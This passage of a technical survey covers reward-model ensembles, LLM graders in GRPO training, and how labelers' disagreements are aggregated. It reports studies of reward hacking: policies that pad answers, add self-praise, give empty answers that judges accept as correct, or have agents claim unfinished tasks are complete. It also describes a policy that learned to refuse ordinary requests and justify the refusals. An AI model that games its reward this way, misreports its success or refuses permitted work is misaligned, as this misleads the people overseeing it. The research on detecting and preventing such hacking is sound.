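Eisenstein and colleagues then combined reward models in groups of five. The members of a *pretrain ensemble* came from different pretraining seeds, while those of a *finetune ensemble* shared one pretrained model and differed only in later training. They used a larger, 11-billion-parameter reward model to compare each ensemble's chosen responses with ordinary responses from the same policy. In best-of-64 selection of Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, the choices of a single reward model won 85.3 percent of these comparisons on average. A finetune ensemble using the mean won 87.3 percent, and a pretrain ensemble won 90.0 percent.

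The rule for combining rewards made less difference than the choice of members. These are the win rates for pretrain ensembles:

| Rule | Reddit summaries, smallest models | Reddit summaries, largest models | Assistant answers, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |
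| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |

With the smallest models, the minimum and the mean minus the deviation did slightly better than the mean. The mean did best with the largest models, and it is the only rule in the table that works without fixing the constants.

Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-n selection does, which gives it more opportunity to exploit errors. For the assistant task with medium-sized reward models, halving the penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the larger model's rating of the resulting policy from 1.83 to 1.51 when a single reward model guided training. With a pretrain ensemble, the same change raised the rating from 2.10 to 2.29. With the smallest reward models, it lowered the rating in both cases, from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single model and from 1.75 to 1.22 for the ensemble.

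The larger reward model may have given scores that were too high, because it was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those preferences, as a judge. Its judgments confirmed that ensembles were better than single models, but also showed more cases in which further optimization made the policy worse.

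### Errors that every member makes

Even the pretrain ensembles did not prevent some kinds of reward hacking. In the assistant task, about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data were lists, and labelers preferred and rejected them equally often. After reinforcement learning, about half of the answers were lists, both for the policy trained with the ensemble and for those trained with three of its five members individually. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the post. When the policy was trained for factual consistency, its news summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

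In each case the members agreed, so no rule based on their disagreement could lower the reward. Labelers slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, but the trained policy wrote summaries far longer than the ones they had preferred. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved to outputs that the reward models' training data didn't cover, where the models all extrapolated in the same way.

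Later theory explains why adding reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when a policy is trained on the average of *n* reward models, its true reward approaches that of the ideal policy, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/√*n*. They assume that the reward models are independent draws whose errors average to zero, and leave systematic bias to future work. If the models all favor lists, averaging more of them brings the policy closer to one that satisfies that preference. Ensembles of LLM graders can fail in the same way during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the average reward from four evaluator models kept rising while accuracy on math problems fell.

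Afrin and Shihab estimated how much independent information a real panel contains. By the variance formula above, *J* judges reduce error as much as this number of independent ones:

*effective number = J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)*

Four reward models from three families (two versions of DeBERTa, one Gemma and one Mistral) had an effective number of about 1.5 independent models, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.55. At that correlation, adding more models to the panel cannot raise the effective number above about 1.8.

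These figures depend on the standard for true quality, which was another reward model. Random error in that standard looks like an error all four judges share, so the real effective number could be higher. It could also be lower, because any error the standard shares with the judges cancels out in the comparison.

A further test used math problems and judged each choice by whether the answer was correct. Five reward models each scored 32 responses to each problem from a small language model that was right only 3 percent of the time. Choosing the response with the highest mean reward gave a correct answer on 10.0 percent of the problems. Using the minimum reward, penalizing disagreement, and weighting the models by the correlations between their errors each gave 10.8 percent, but that difference is not reliable on 120 problems. The full panel beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage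 points, though its clearer effect was to reduce the inflation of the winning scores.

### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Reward models usually start as general language models, so some of their preferences may predate the human labels they are trained on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten leading reward models, each based on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model on the same preferences. The Gemma-based model gave its highest rewards to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

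Across the ten models and 54 versions of the prompt, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models had the same leanings before any reward training. These leanings are a form of idiosyncrasy, so correcting a model's offset would not remove them.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. With another dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after that much data. Two publicly available models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 comparisons, although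 their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its leanings too.

One-word answers are very different from the responses that reward models normally score, so it is unclear how much these leanings affect ordinary use. A practical step is to choose ensemble members with different base models, because a preference for "Freedom" and one for "Love" would partly cancel when averaged. But comparing model families reveals only the leanings they don't share, and Afrin and Shihab's mixed panel still had highly correlated errors.

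Ensembles that use less compute usually build all their members on one pretrained model. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys several designs that do this without running several complete models, including one that attaches multiple scoring layers to a shared model and one that adds a different small set of trainable weights for each member. The finetune ensembles that gained less in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments also shared one pretrained model.

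### When more selection makes the choice worse

In the normal model, selection always helps on average. Both the real and false parts of the gain grow with the number of responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that this model is incomplete, because its experiments found that true reward eventually fell as the proxy's reward kept rising.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when true quality has an upper limit, the effect of increasing *n* depends on how common very large errors are. With normally distributed errors, increasing *n* keeps improving the choice. With Laplace errors, whose extremes are more common, the improvement levels off. If extreme errors are more common still, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error, and the winner is eventually no better than a random response.

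The choice can become worse than random if the judge is less accurate about bad responses. Suppose half of the responses are good, with a true quality of 1, and the judge's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are bad, with a true quality of 0, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. Good responses are about three times as likely as bad ones to score above 1. But a score above 3 requires an error of four standard deviations for a good response and only three for a bad one, so such a score is about 43 times as likely to come from a bad response. This judge would therefore help when choosing between two responses but be worse than random when choosing among thousands.

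This seems to be uncommon with real reward models at moderate *n*. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 responses per prompt and checkable answers. The few clear failures among the highest-scoring responses were all in code generation. Gui and colleagues also hid the questions from a reward model that scored answers to math problems. Its choices were most accurate with 4 responses and 6 percentage points less accurate with 256. With the questions visible, accuracy did not clearly decline.

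A developer can check for this by labeling a sample of responses as correct or incorrect and measuring how often the highest-scoring ones are correct. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't affect the result, because the check uses only the order of rewards within each prompt. The check also detects errors that a whole ensemble shares, since the labels come from outside the ensemble. But a test with 32 responses per prompt can't rule out a decline at 1,000, because the highest-scoring response in a thousand will rarely be among the 32.

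## Reinforcement learning against LLM graders

Best-of-n selection uses a judge's scores to choose among existing responses. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the policy, which then writes new responses for the judge to score, so an error that raises a score once can affect thousands of later responses. When no program can check the answers, developers often get the reward from an LLM grader with a rubric, which lists what a good answer to the particular prompt should contain.

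### One judge's offset cancels

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, has the policy write a group of responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning models, credits the method to the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper and gives the formula for a response's advantage:

*advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

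Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a judge gives three responses 3, 5 and 7. The mean is 5 and the sample standard deviation is 2, so the advantages are −1, 0 and +1. A judge who is two points harsher gives 1, 3 and 5, which lowers the mean by two points and leaves the advantages unchanged. A judge who doubles every gap gives 1, 5 and 9, which doubles the standard deviation and also leaves the advantages unchanged. When one judge scores the whole group, its offset and its use of the scale therefore both cancel. The exception is a judge so lenient that every response gets the top mark, because all the advantages are then zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

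Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't remove idiosyncrasy or repeat noise, and dividing by the standard deviation can magnify them. If three equally good responses get 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 because of repeat noise, their advantages are still −1, 0 and +1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In its experiments with a reward model, leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of the responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes the division because it gives prompts unequal weight depending on how much their rewards vary. Subtracting only the mean still removes the judge's offset, but a judge that spreads its scores widely then causes larger updates.

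### Different judges in one group

The offset stops canceling if a developer divides a group of responses between judges to save time or money. In this example, a lenient judge adds one point to the true quality and a harsh judge subtracts one:

| Response | Quality | Advantage with one judge | Judge in the split group | Score | Advantage in the split group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1.16 | Lenient | 5 | −0.87 |
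| 2 | 5 | −0.39 | Lenient | 6 | +0.87 |
| 3 | 6 | +0.39 | Harsh | 5 | −0.87 |
| 4 | 7 | +1.16 | Harsh | 6 | +0.87 |

Neither judge has any idiosyncrasy or repeat noise, yet training now discourages response 3 and encourages response 2, which is worse.

If responses are assigned to judges at random, these errors have no consistent direction, so they slow training more than they misdirect it. The danger is greater if the assignment depends on the response. Suppose long responses go to a lenient judge because it can handle long inputs. The policy can then raise its reward by writing longer responses, even if neither judge prefers them.

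Zhu and colleagues rotate judges so that their offsets balance out over a benchmark's many questions. Inside a GRPO group, the same rotation would cause this problem, because only one of the judges scores each response. A developer who wants to use several judges cheaply can instead rotate them between prompts, so that one judge scores all the responses to each prompt.

### The judge with the widest scale

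Having every judge score every response removes the offsets, but not the differences in how widely judges spread their scores. Suppose one judge gives three responses 2, 5 and 8, and another gives them 6, 5 and 4. The judges rank the responses in opposite orders, but the averages are 4, 5 and 6, so training follows the judge whose scores are more spread out.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely the advantage follows each reward when GRPO adds several together. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the result is

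*correlation of a reward with the advantage = its standard deviation ÷ standard deviation of the sum*

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25), or about 5.1. Their correlations with the sum are therefore 0.20 and 0.98, so the narrower reward has almost no influence on it. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the one with the largest scale accounts for 91 percent of the total variance.

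Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. These rewards measure different things, unlike scores from two judges of overall quality, but they combine in the same way, and the readability scores varied more. With a Llama model as the policy, ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of the trained model's outputs contained no Japanese. GPT-4o-mini, which took no part in the training, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36 percent of the time.

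The remedy is to compute a separate advantage for each reward and then add the advantages. In the example with two opposed judges, this gives −1, 0, +1 and +1, 0, −1, which sum to zero for every response. With this change, the Llama model's accuracy rose slightly to 0.66, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations 69 percent of the time. *GDPO* (2026) also normalizes each reward within the group, then rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

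Normalizing each judge's scores separately gives every judge the same spread, but not the same influence on the total. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards still gain extra weight. Suppose two of three judges have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with the third. After normalization, each judge's covariance with the sum is its own variance of 1 plus its correlations with the others, or 1.8 for each of the similar judges and 1 for the third. If the two judges are similar because they both overrate long answers, normalization won't reduce that preference. It can also amplify the noise of a judge that sees hardly any difference between the responses, since it scales that noise to the same spread as the other judges' scores.

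### Changing only the judge

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested how much the choice of judge matters in practice. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The judge read each response with its rubric and gave one overall rating. The researchers kept the rubrics fixed and changed only the judges, then tested the resulting policies on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed grading criteria. GPT-4o-mini graded the test, although it was also one of the training judges, so they had GLM-5.3-Flash regrade most of the policies' answers:

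| Source of the training reward | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with filter | 0.347 | 0.322 |
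| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted with filter | 0.364 | 0.355 |

Changing a single judge moved the score from 0.296 to 0.339. A constant difference in leniency can't explain this, because each judge scored whole groups, so its offset canceled. The judges must have favored different responses, or differed in how reliably they separated good responses from bad ones. Some of the spread may also be chance, because the HealthBench confidence intervals (about ±0.01) account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

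The judges also differed in how they rewarded length. In a smaller test that cut responses off at about 1,000 tokens, 97 percent of responses from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 4,000 characters, compared with 16 percent for the policy trained with Gemini and 4 percent for the untrained model. The gpt-oss policy scored 0.208 in this test, below the untrained model's 0.266, although it did well when it could finish its responses. Adding a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini halved response length without lowering the score.

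### Averaging, filtering and weighting

The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek, which gave the weaker judge half the weight, scored 0.307, between the two judges' individual scores.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues then added a disagreement filter. If a response's two ratings differ by more than 30 percent of the scale (1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5), the filter replaces that response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. The response then has an advantage of zero, so it doesn't affect training. The filter removed about 5 percent of the responses and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347.

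That result is fragile. On a sample of 1,000 test prompts, the policy scored 0.314 with no filter, 0.330 with the 1.2-point threshold, 0.301 with a 1.0-point threshold, and 0.273 with a 1.4-point threshold, which removed only 2 percent of the responses. There is no obvious reason why removing 2 percent would hurt so much if removing 5 percent helps, so differences between training runs probably explain much of the variation. The researchers also chose the threshold for this pair using prompts from the test benchmark. When GLM-5.3-Flash did the grading, the policy trained with the filtered pair scored 0.322, below the one trained with DeepSeek alone.

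The best method also weights each judge by its confidence. It uses the probabilities that the judge gives the possible ratings to calculate an average rating and a variance. The weight is

*weight = 1 ÷ (1 + variance)*

Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, and another is evenly split between 2 and 4. The second judge's rating has an average of 3 and a variance of 1, so that judge gets a weight of ½, compared with 1 for the first. The combined rating is (4 + ½ × 3) ÷ 1½ = 3.67, rather than the plain average of 3.5. Gemini doesn't provide these probabilities, so the researchers used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini instead. Weighting scored 0.330 without the filter, slightly worse than either judge alone, and 0.364 with it.

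This is the stronger of the two results. On a separate half of the test prompts, used to check the threshold, the policy still scored 2.3 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on the best single judge's grades when GLM-5.3-Flash did the grading. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's grades lost 3.1 points when GLM graded it, which suggests that training had partly fitted it to GPT-4o-mini's preferences. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with known answers, the policy trained with the weighted and filtered pair of judges scored 0.412 and the one trained with the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not significant over five training runs.

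The filter's benefit also depends on the judges and the rewards it is combined with. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, filtering a plain average of whole-number ratings scored 0.295, well below either judge alone. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the whole reward and DeepSeek only helped to filter, the score was 0.342, barely above GPT-4o-mini's usual 0.339.

### An offset can look like a dispute

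The filter compares raw ratings, so a difference in leniency can count as a disagreement about a response. Suppose GPT-4o-mini usually rates responses one point above DeepSeek. If GPT-4o-mini gives a response 4.3 and DeepSeek gives it 3.0, the gap is only 0.3 points larger than usual, but the filter removes the response. If GPT-4o-mini gives another response 3 and DeepSeek gives it 4, the gap is two points away from the usual one, but the filter keeps the response because the raw ratings are only one point apart.

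Four further training runs, which paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, had a similar result. The filter removed about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6 percent of the removed responses higher than the DeepSeek model had. If the judges had disagreed mostly about individual responses, each would have given the higher rating in a fair share of cases.

The pattern could instead come from idiosyncrasy. Liu, Harrington and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini applies rubric items less strictly. For example, one rubric required a response to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 to a response that said overriding the refusal could be justified, and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. A judge that overlooks violations is lenient only toward responses that contain them, so its leniency is idiosyncrasy rather than a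 constant offset.

Subtracting each judge's usual offset before comparing the ratings would stop the filter from removing responses just because one judge is more lenient. It would not help with the bone marrow response, where the stricter judge was right. The filter sets the advantage to zero, so a bad response goes unpenalized. The researchers warn that the filter could similarly discard a case in which only one judge detects a safety problem.

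Confidence weighting also brings offsets back into the reward. Suppose a lenient judge scores two responses 4 and a strict judge scores both 3. If both judges are certain about the first response, its reward is 3.5. If the strict judge is unsure about the second, that response's reward is 3.67, as in the calculation above. The second response gets a higher reward even though neither judge scored it higher. If the judges were equally lenient, the weights would not affect the reward here. A policy could therefore increase its reward by writing responses that leave the strict judge unsure.

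### Gains that a panel rejects

A rising reward can mean that the policy is improving or that it is finding responses the judge overrates. To distinguish the two, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a panel of models that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) check the credit that the training judge gave. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using a single judge to decide whether each response met each rubric criterion. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and gpt-oss-120b in others. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76 to 83 percent of criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92 percent.

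Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They measured the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members said the response did not meet:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

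The share of false credit could rise without growing exploitation if the policy ran out of real improvements. But GPT-4o-mini's rewards kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b kept its gains. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in false credit under GPT-4o-mini.

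The panel is an imperfect standard. On separate responses that medical and science experts had graded, its members scored between 79 and 81 on a 100-point measure of agreement with the experts, and gpt-oss-120b scored 80. Some of the credit that the panel rejected in the gpt-oss-120b runs may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored only 75 to 76, which gives more reason to trust the panel over it.

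The training judges credited responses that met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b would therefore reduce the number of errors without eliminating any of the three kinds.

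A panel that uses the same rubric also can't detect what the rubric leaves out. With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b over the original model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, so the policy could raise its score by adding more.

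In the comparison without rubrics, the judges were instructed to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one that lists many items and gets several wrong, which probably favored the original model somewhat. Still, the drop in factual correctness would matter under most standards.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no other judges. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw in the rubric.

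### Adding a known bias

Natural judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a bias of their own. One LLM judge scored each response against the rubric, and another checked whether it had a particular feature. The training reward was

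*reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the feature is present*

The researchers also tracked the rubric score alone as a reference. They used four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific format. They tested each one separately on instruction-following and medical tasks, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy.

In six of the eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score leveled off or fell. The researchers dated the start of reward hacking to the step when the gap between the two rewards passed a threshold and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses:

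| Task | Added preference | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, and a ratio above 1 means it was more common in successful ones. Within each task, the policy exploited a feature sooner when its ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers it appears in, so the policy produces it more often and collects more of the bonus. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as how common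 each feature was to begin with.

The damage also showed up on HealthBench. The model scored 47.4 after medical training without an added bias, but 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise, which was below its score of 42.8 before training. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares pairs of general answers, the instruction-following model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the one trained without a bonus. The researchers suspect that this judge shared some of the preferences that training had exploited.

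### Which errors a policy finds first

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether a judge's exploitable errors could be predicted before training. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model working on math problems with whole-number answers. LLM judges compared its answers with the correct ones, and their verdicts were the only reward. A separate program also checked the answers, but its results didn't influence training.

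Lyu and colleagues measured how often judges accepted answers that contained no solution. They used 14 known types of such answers, such as near-empty responses and bare assurances that the answer is correct. For each judge and type, they calculated the false-positive rate, the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted such an answer.

The policy almost never wrote these answers by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers added each type to a short round of preliminary training, where it made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They assigned these percentages so that they were unrelated to the false-positive rates. They then trained the policy for 300 steps with four core judges, a hard and an easy pool of problems, and three seeds, making 24 runs. The policy had originally solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to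 seven. Nine more runs used three other judges on the hard problems, and three control runs omitted the added examples.

A judge's error can affect training only if the policy produces the answer and the judge accepts it. The prediction therefore multiplies the two rates by the number of responses per step:

*exposure = 256 × share of responses of this type × false-positive rate*

If the policy gives one type of empty answer 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts it on 20 percent of problems, about 2.0 such answers per step earn a reward. If the policy gives another type 0.3 percent of the time and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, only 0.7 per step earn a reward. Training should therefore find the first type sooner, even though its false-positive rate is lower.

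The policy came to exploit a judge in 12 of the 33 runs with added examples, and in all 12 it first exploited the type with the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone would have identified the first type in 6 of these runs, and the policy's own tendency to produce each type would have identified it in 2. The 12 runs are not fully independent because they began from only three versions of the policy. But Lyu and colleagues also ran six new tests with only two types in each, chosen so that exposure and one of its components predicted different types would be exploited first. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

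A more accurate judge was not necessarily safer. One core judge had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the model it was built from, but it accepted some empty answers much more often. On hard problems, the policy exploited this judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one. Another core judge accepted each of the 14 types of empty answer on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and the policy never exploited it.

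All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, and GRPO's formula helps explain why. If a judge accepts a share *q* of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

*√(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)*

An empty answer that is the only accepted response in its group of eight has an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.54 if the judge accepts six of the eight. The judges accepted about the same share of empty answers on hard and easy problems, but each one received about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the gap.

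Fixing one error doesn't make a judge safe. The researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected the type of empty answer the policy had originally exploited. The policy exploited another type in every run, and the rule delayed this by only 10 to 20 steps. Exposure predicted the new type in three of the four runs, but it is less useful for predicting what happens after the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a type that had lower exposure before training but that the judge accepted more often.

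The experiments used small models on one kind of task, and the added examples made empty answers much more common than they would naturally be. A larger policy might also find errors outside the 14 types. Sampling the policy is useful as well as testing the judge, because a list of the judge's mistakes doesn't show which ones the policy is likely to reach.

### When another judge makes the same mistake

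A second judge can expose reward hacking only if it doesn't make the error that the policy has learned to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found cases where a second judge exposed the hacking and cases where it didn't. They trained smaller Qwen models to imitate the 0-to-9 ratings of a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, then used these smaller judges to provide the reward for training several policies.

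Some of the small judges gave a rating immediately. Most policies trained with them eventually got the top rating from their training judge, but the reference judge's ratings rose at first and then fell. The errors were specific enough to the small judges that gpt-oss-120b could detect them. Larger training judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it.

Other small judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and wrote out their own reasoning before judging. The policies trained with them got high ratings from the reference judge too. The researchers read the responses of one such policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that made the refusal seem correct. Changing the reference judge's instructions to warn against this didn't help.

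The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, scoring 89.6 on creative writing compared with 85.2 for Gemini 2.5. A panel of the training judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would therefore have rewarded many of these responses, leaving little for a disagreement filter to remove. The three judges are not independent, since the training judge learned from gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. When the small judges learned to reason without seeing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, its scores again revealed the hacking. This suggests that copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also copied some of its weaknesses.

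Choosing less closely related judges helps only up to a point. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that errors in a panel of nine had an average correlation of 0.39, making the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and errors remained correlated across model families and prompt styles. These figures describe ordinary test items, but a policy in training is not limited to such items and gains most from responses that the whole panel overrates.

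*OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate computers and found that every model family tended to accept unfinished tasks as complete. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so an agent trained on their verdicts could increase its reward by claiming success.

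The exposure calculation also applies to a panel that rewards an answer only when every judge accepts it. Suppose the policy produces an empty answer 4 percent of the time and each judge accepts it on 60 percent of problems. With one judge, the exposure is 6.1 rewarded responses per step. If the judges' errors are independent, it falls to 3.7 with two judges, 2.2 with three and 1.3 with four. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy exploited no type of bad answer with an exposure below 1.9, so four such judges might be enough. If the judges all accept the empty answer on the same 60 percent of problems, the exposure stays at 6.1 however many judges the developer adds. Before training, a developer should measure how often the whole panel accepts each type of bad answer, as well as how often each judge does.

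## Preference labelers who want different things

People who label preferences may disagree because they want different answers. For example, a nurse and a worried parent could each have good reason to prefer a different explanation of the same disease. The panels and filters in reinforcement learning, however, treat disagreement between judges as a sign that one of them is wrong.

Since a labeler's offset cancels when she compares two responses, any disagreement with other labelers is idiosyncrasy or repeat noise.

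### The same votes from different labelers

If labelers choose response A over response B 60 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41, whatever the reason for the split. The labelers might all find the responses nearly equal, and each pick A six times out of ten. Or 60 percent might always prefer A because it is short, while the rest always prefer B because it is detailed. Or 40 percent might choose B because they know the subject well enough to see that A contains a mistake.

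Asking the same people again shows whether a 60/40 split comes from indifference or settled opinion. In either case, two labels from different people match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. Two labels from the same person also match 52 percent of the time if everyone is indifferent, but they always match if opinions are settled. To separate taste from expertise, someone has to check A for the mistake, because a reader who has spotted it is as consistent across repeats as one who likes detail.

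In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) ask whether each item a classifier labels has a correct answer, and whether an error does the same harm on obvious items as on borderline ones. A tumor is either present or not, and missing it does the patient the same harm no matter how many radiologists would have seen it. Disagreement among radiologists is therefore error, and the classifier should be judged against a biopsy or some other outcome. For questions with no such standard, such as whether a joke is funny, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the scores.

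Scoring a classifier against individual raters instead of their majority vote can change which errors matter most. Suppose 90 percent of raters would remove one comment and 60 percent would remove another. The majority would remove both, so under majority scoring the classifier loses the same amount for keeping either one. Under individual scoring, keeping the first comment lowers agreement by 80 points (from 90 to 10 percent), while keeping the second lowers it by only 20 (from 60 to 40 percent).

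### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. The labeler's identity is hidden context when developers pool labels anonymously. So is the criterion each labeler applied, if some judged helpfulness and others judged safety.

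Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 60 percent of the students slightly prefer general advice, and the other 40 percent badly need to hear about the grant:

| Response | Benefit to high-income students (60%) | Benefit to low-income students (40%) | Average benefit | Share of votes |
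|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Grant information | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 40% |

The reward model learns to prefer general advice, although grant information does far more good on average. If the grant were worth only 0.5 to each low-income student, its average benefit would be 0.2 and general advice would be better, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, however many it has, because different benefits can produce the same votes.

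Asking for ratings instead of votes would show how strongly people feel, and a model fitted to ratings by ordinary regression learns the average rating. But ratings also bring back differences in how people use the scale. If one student gives a 10 and another gives a 1, they may have different needs or only different habits with the scale.

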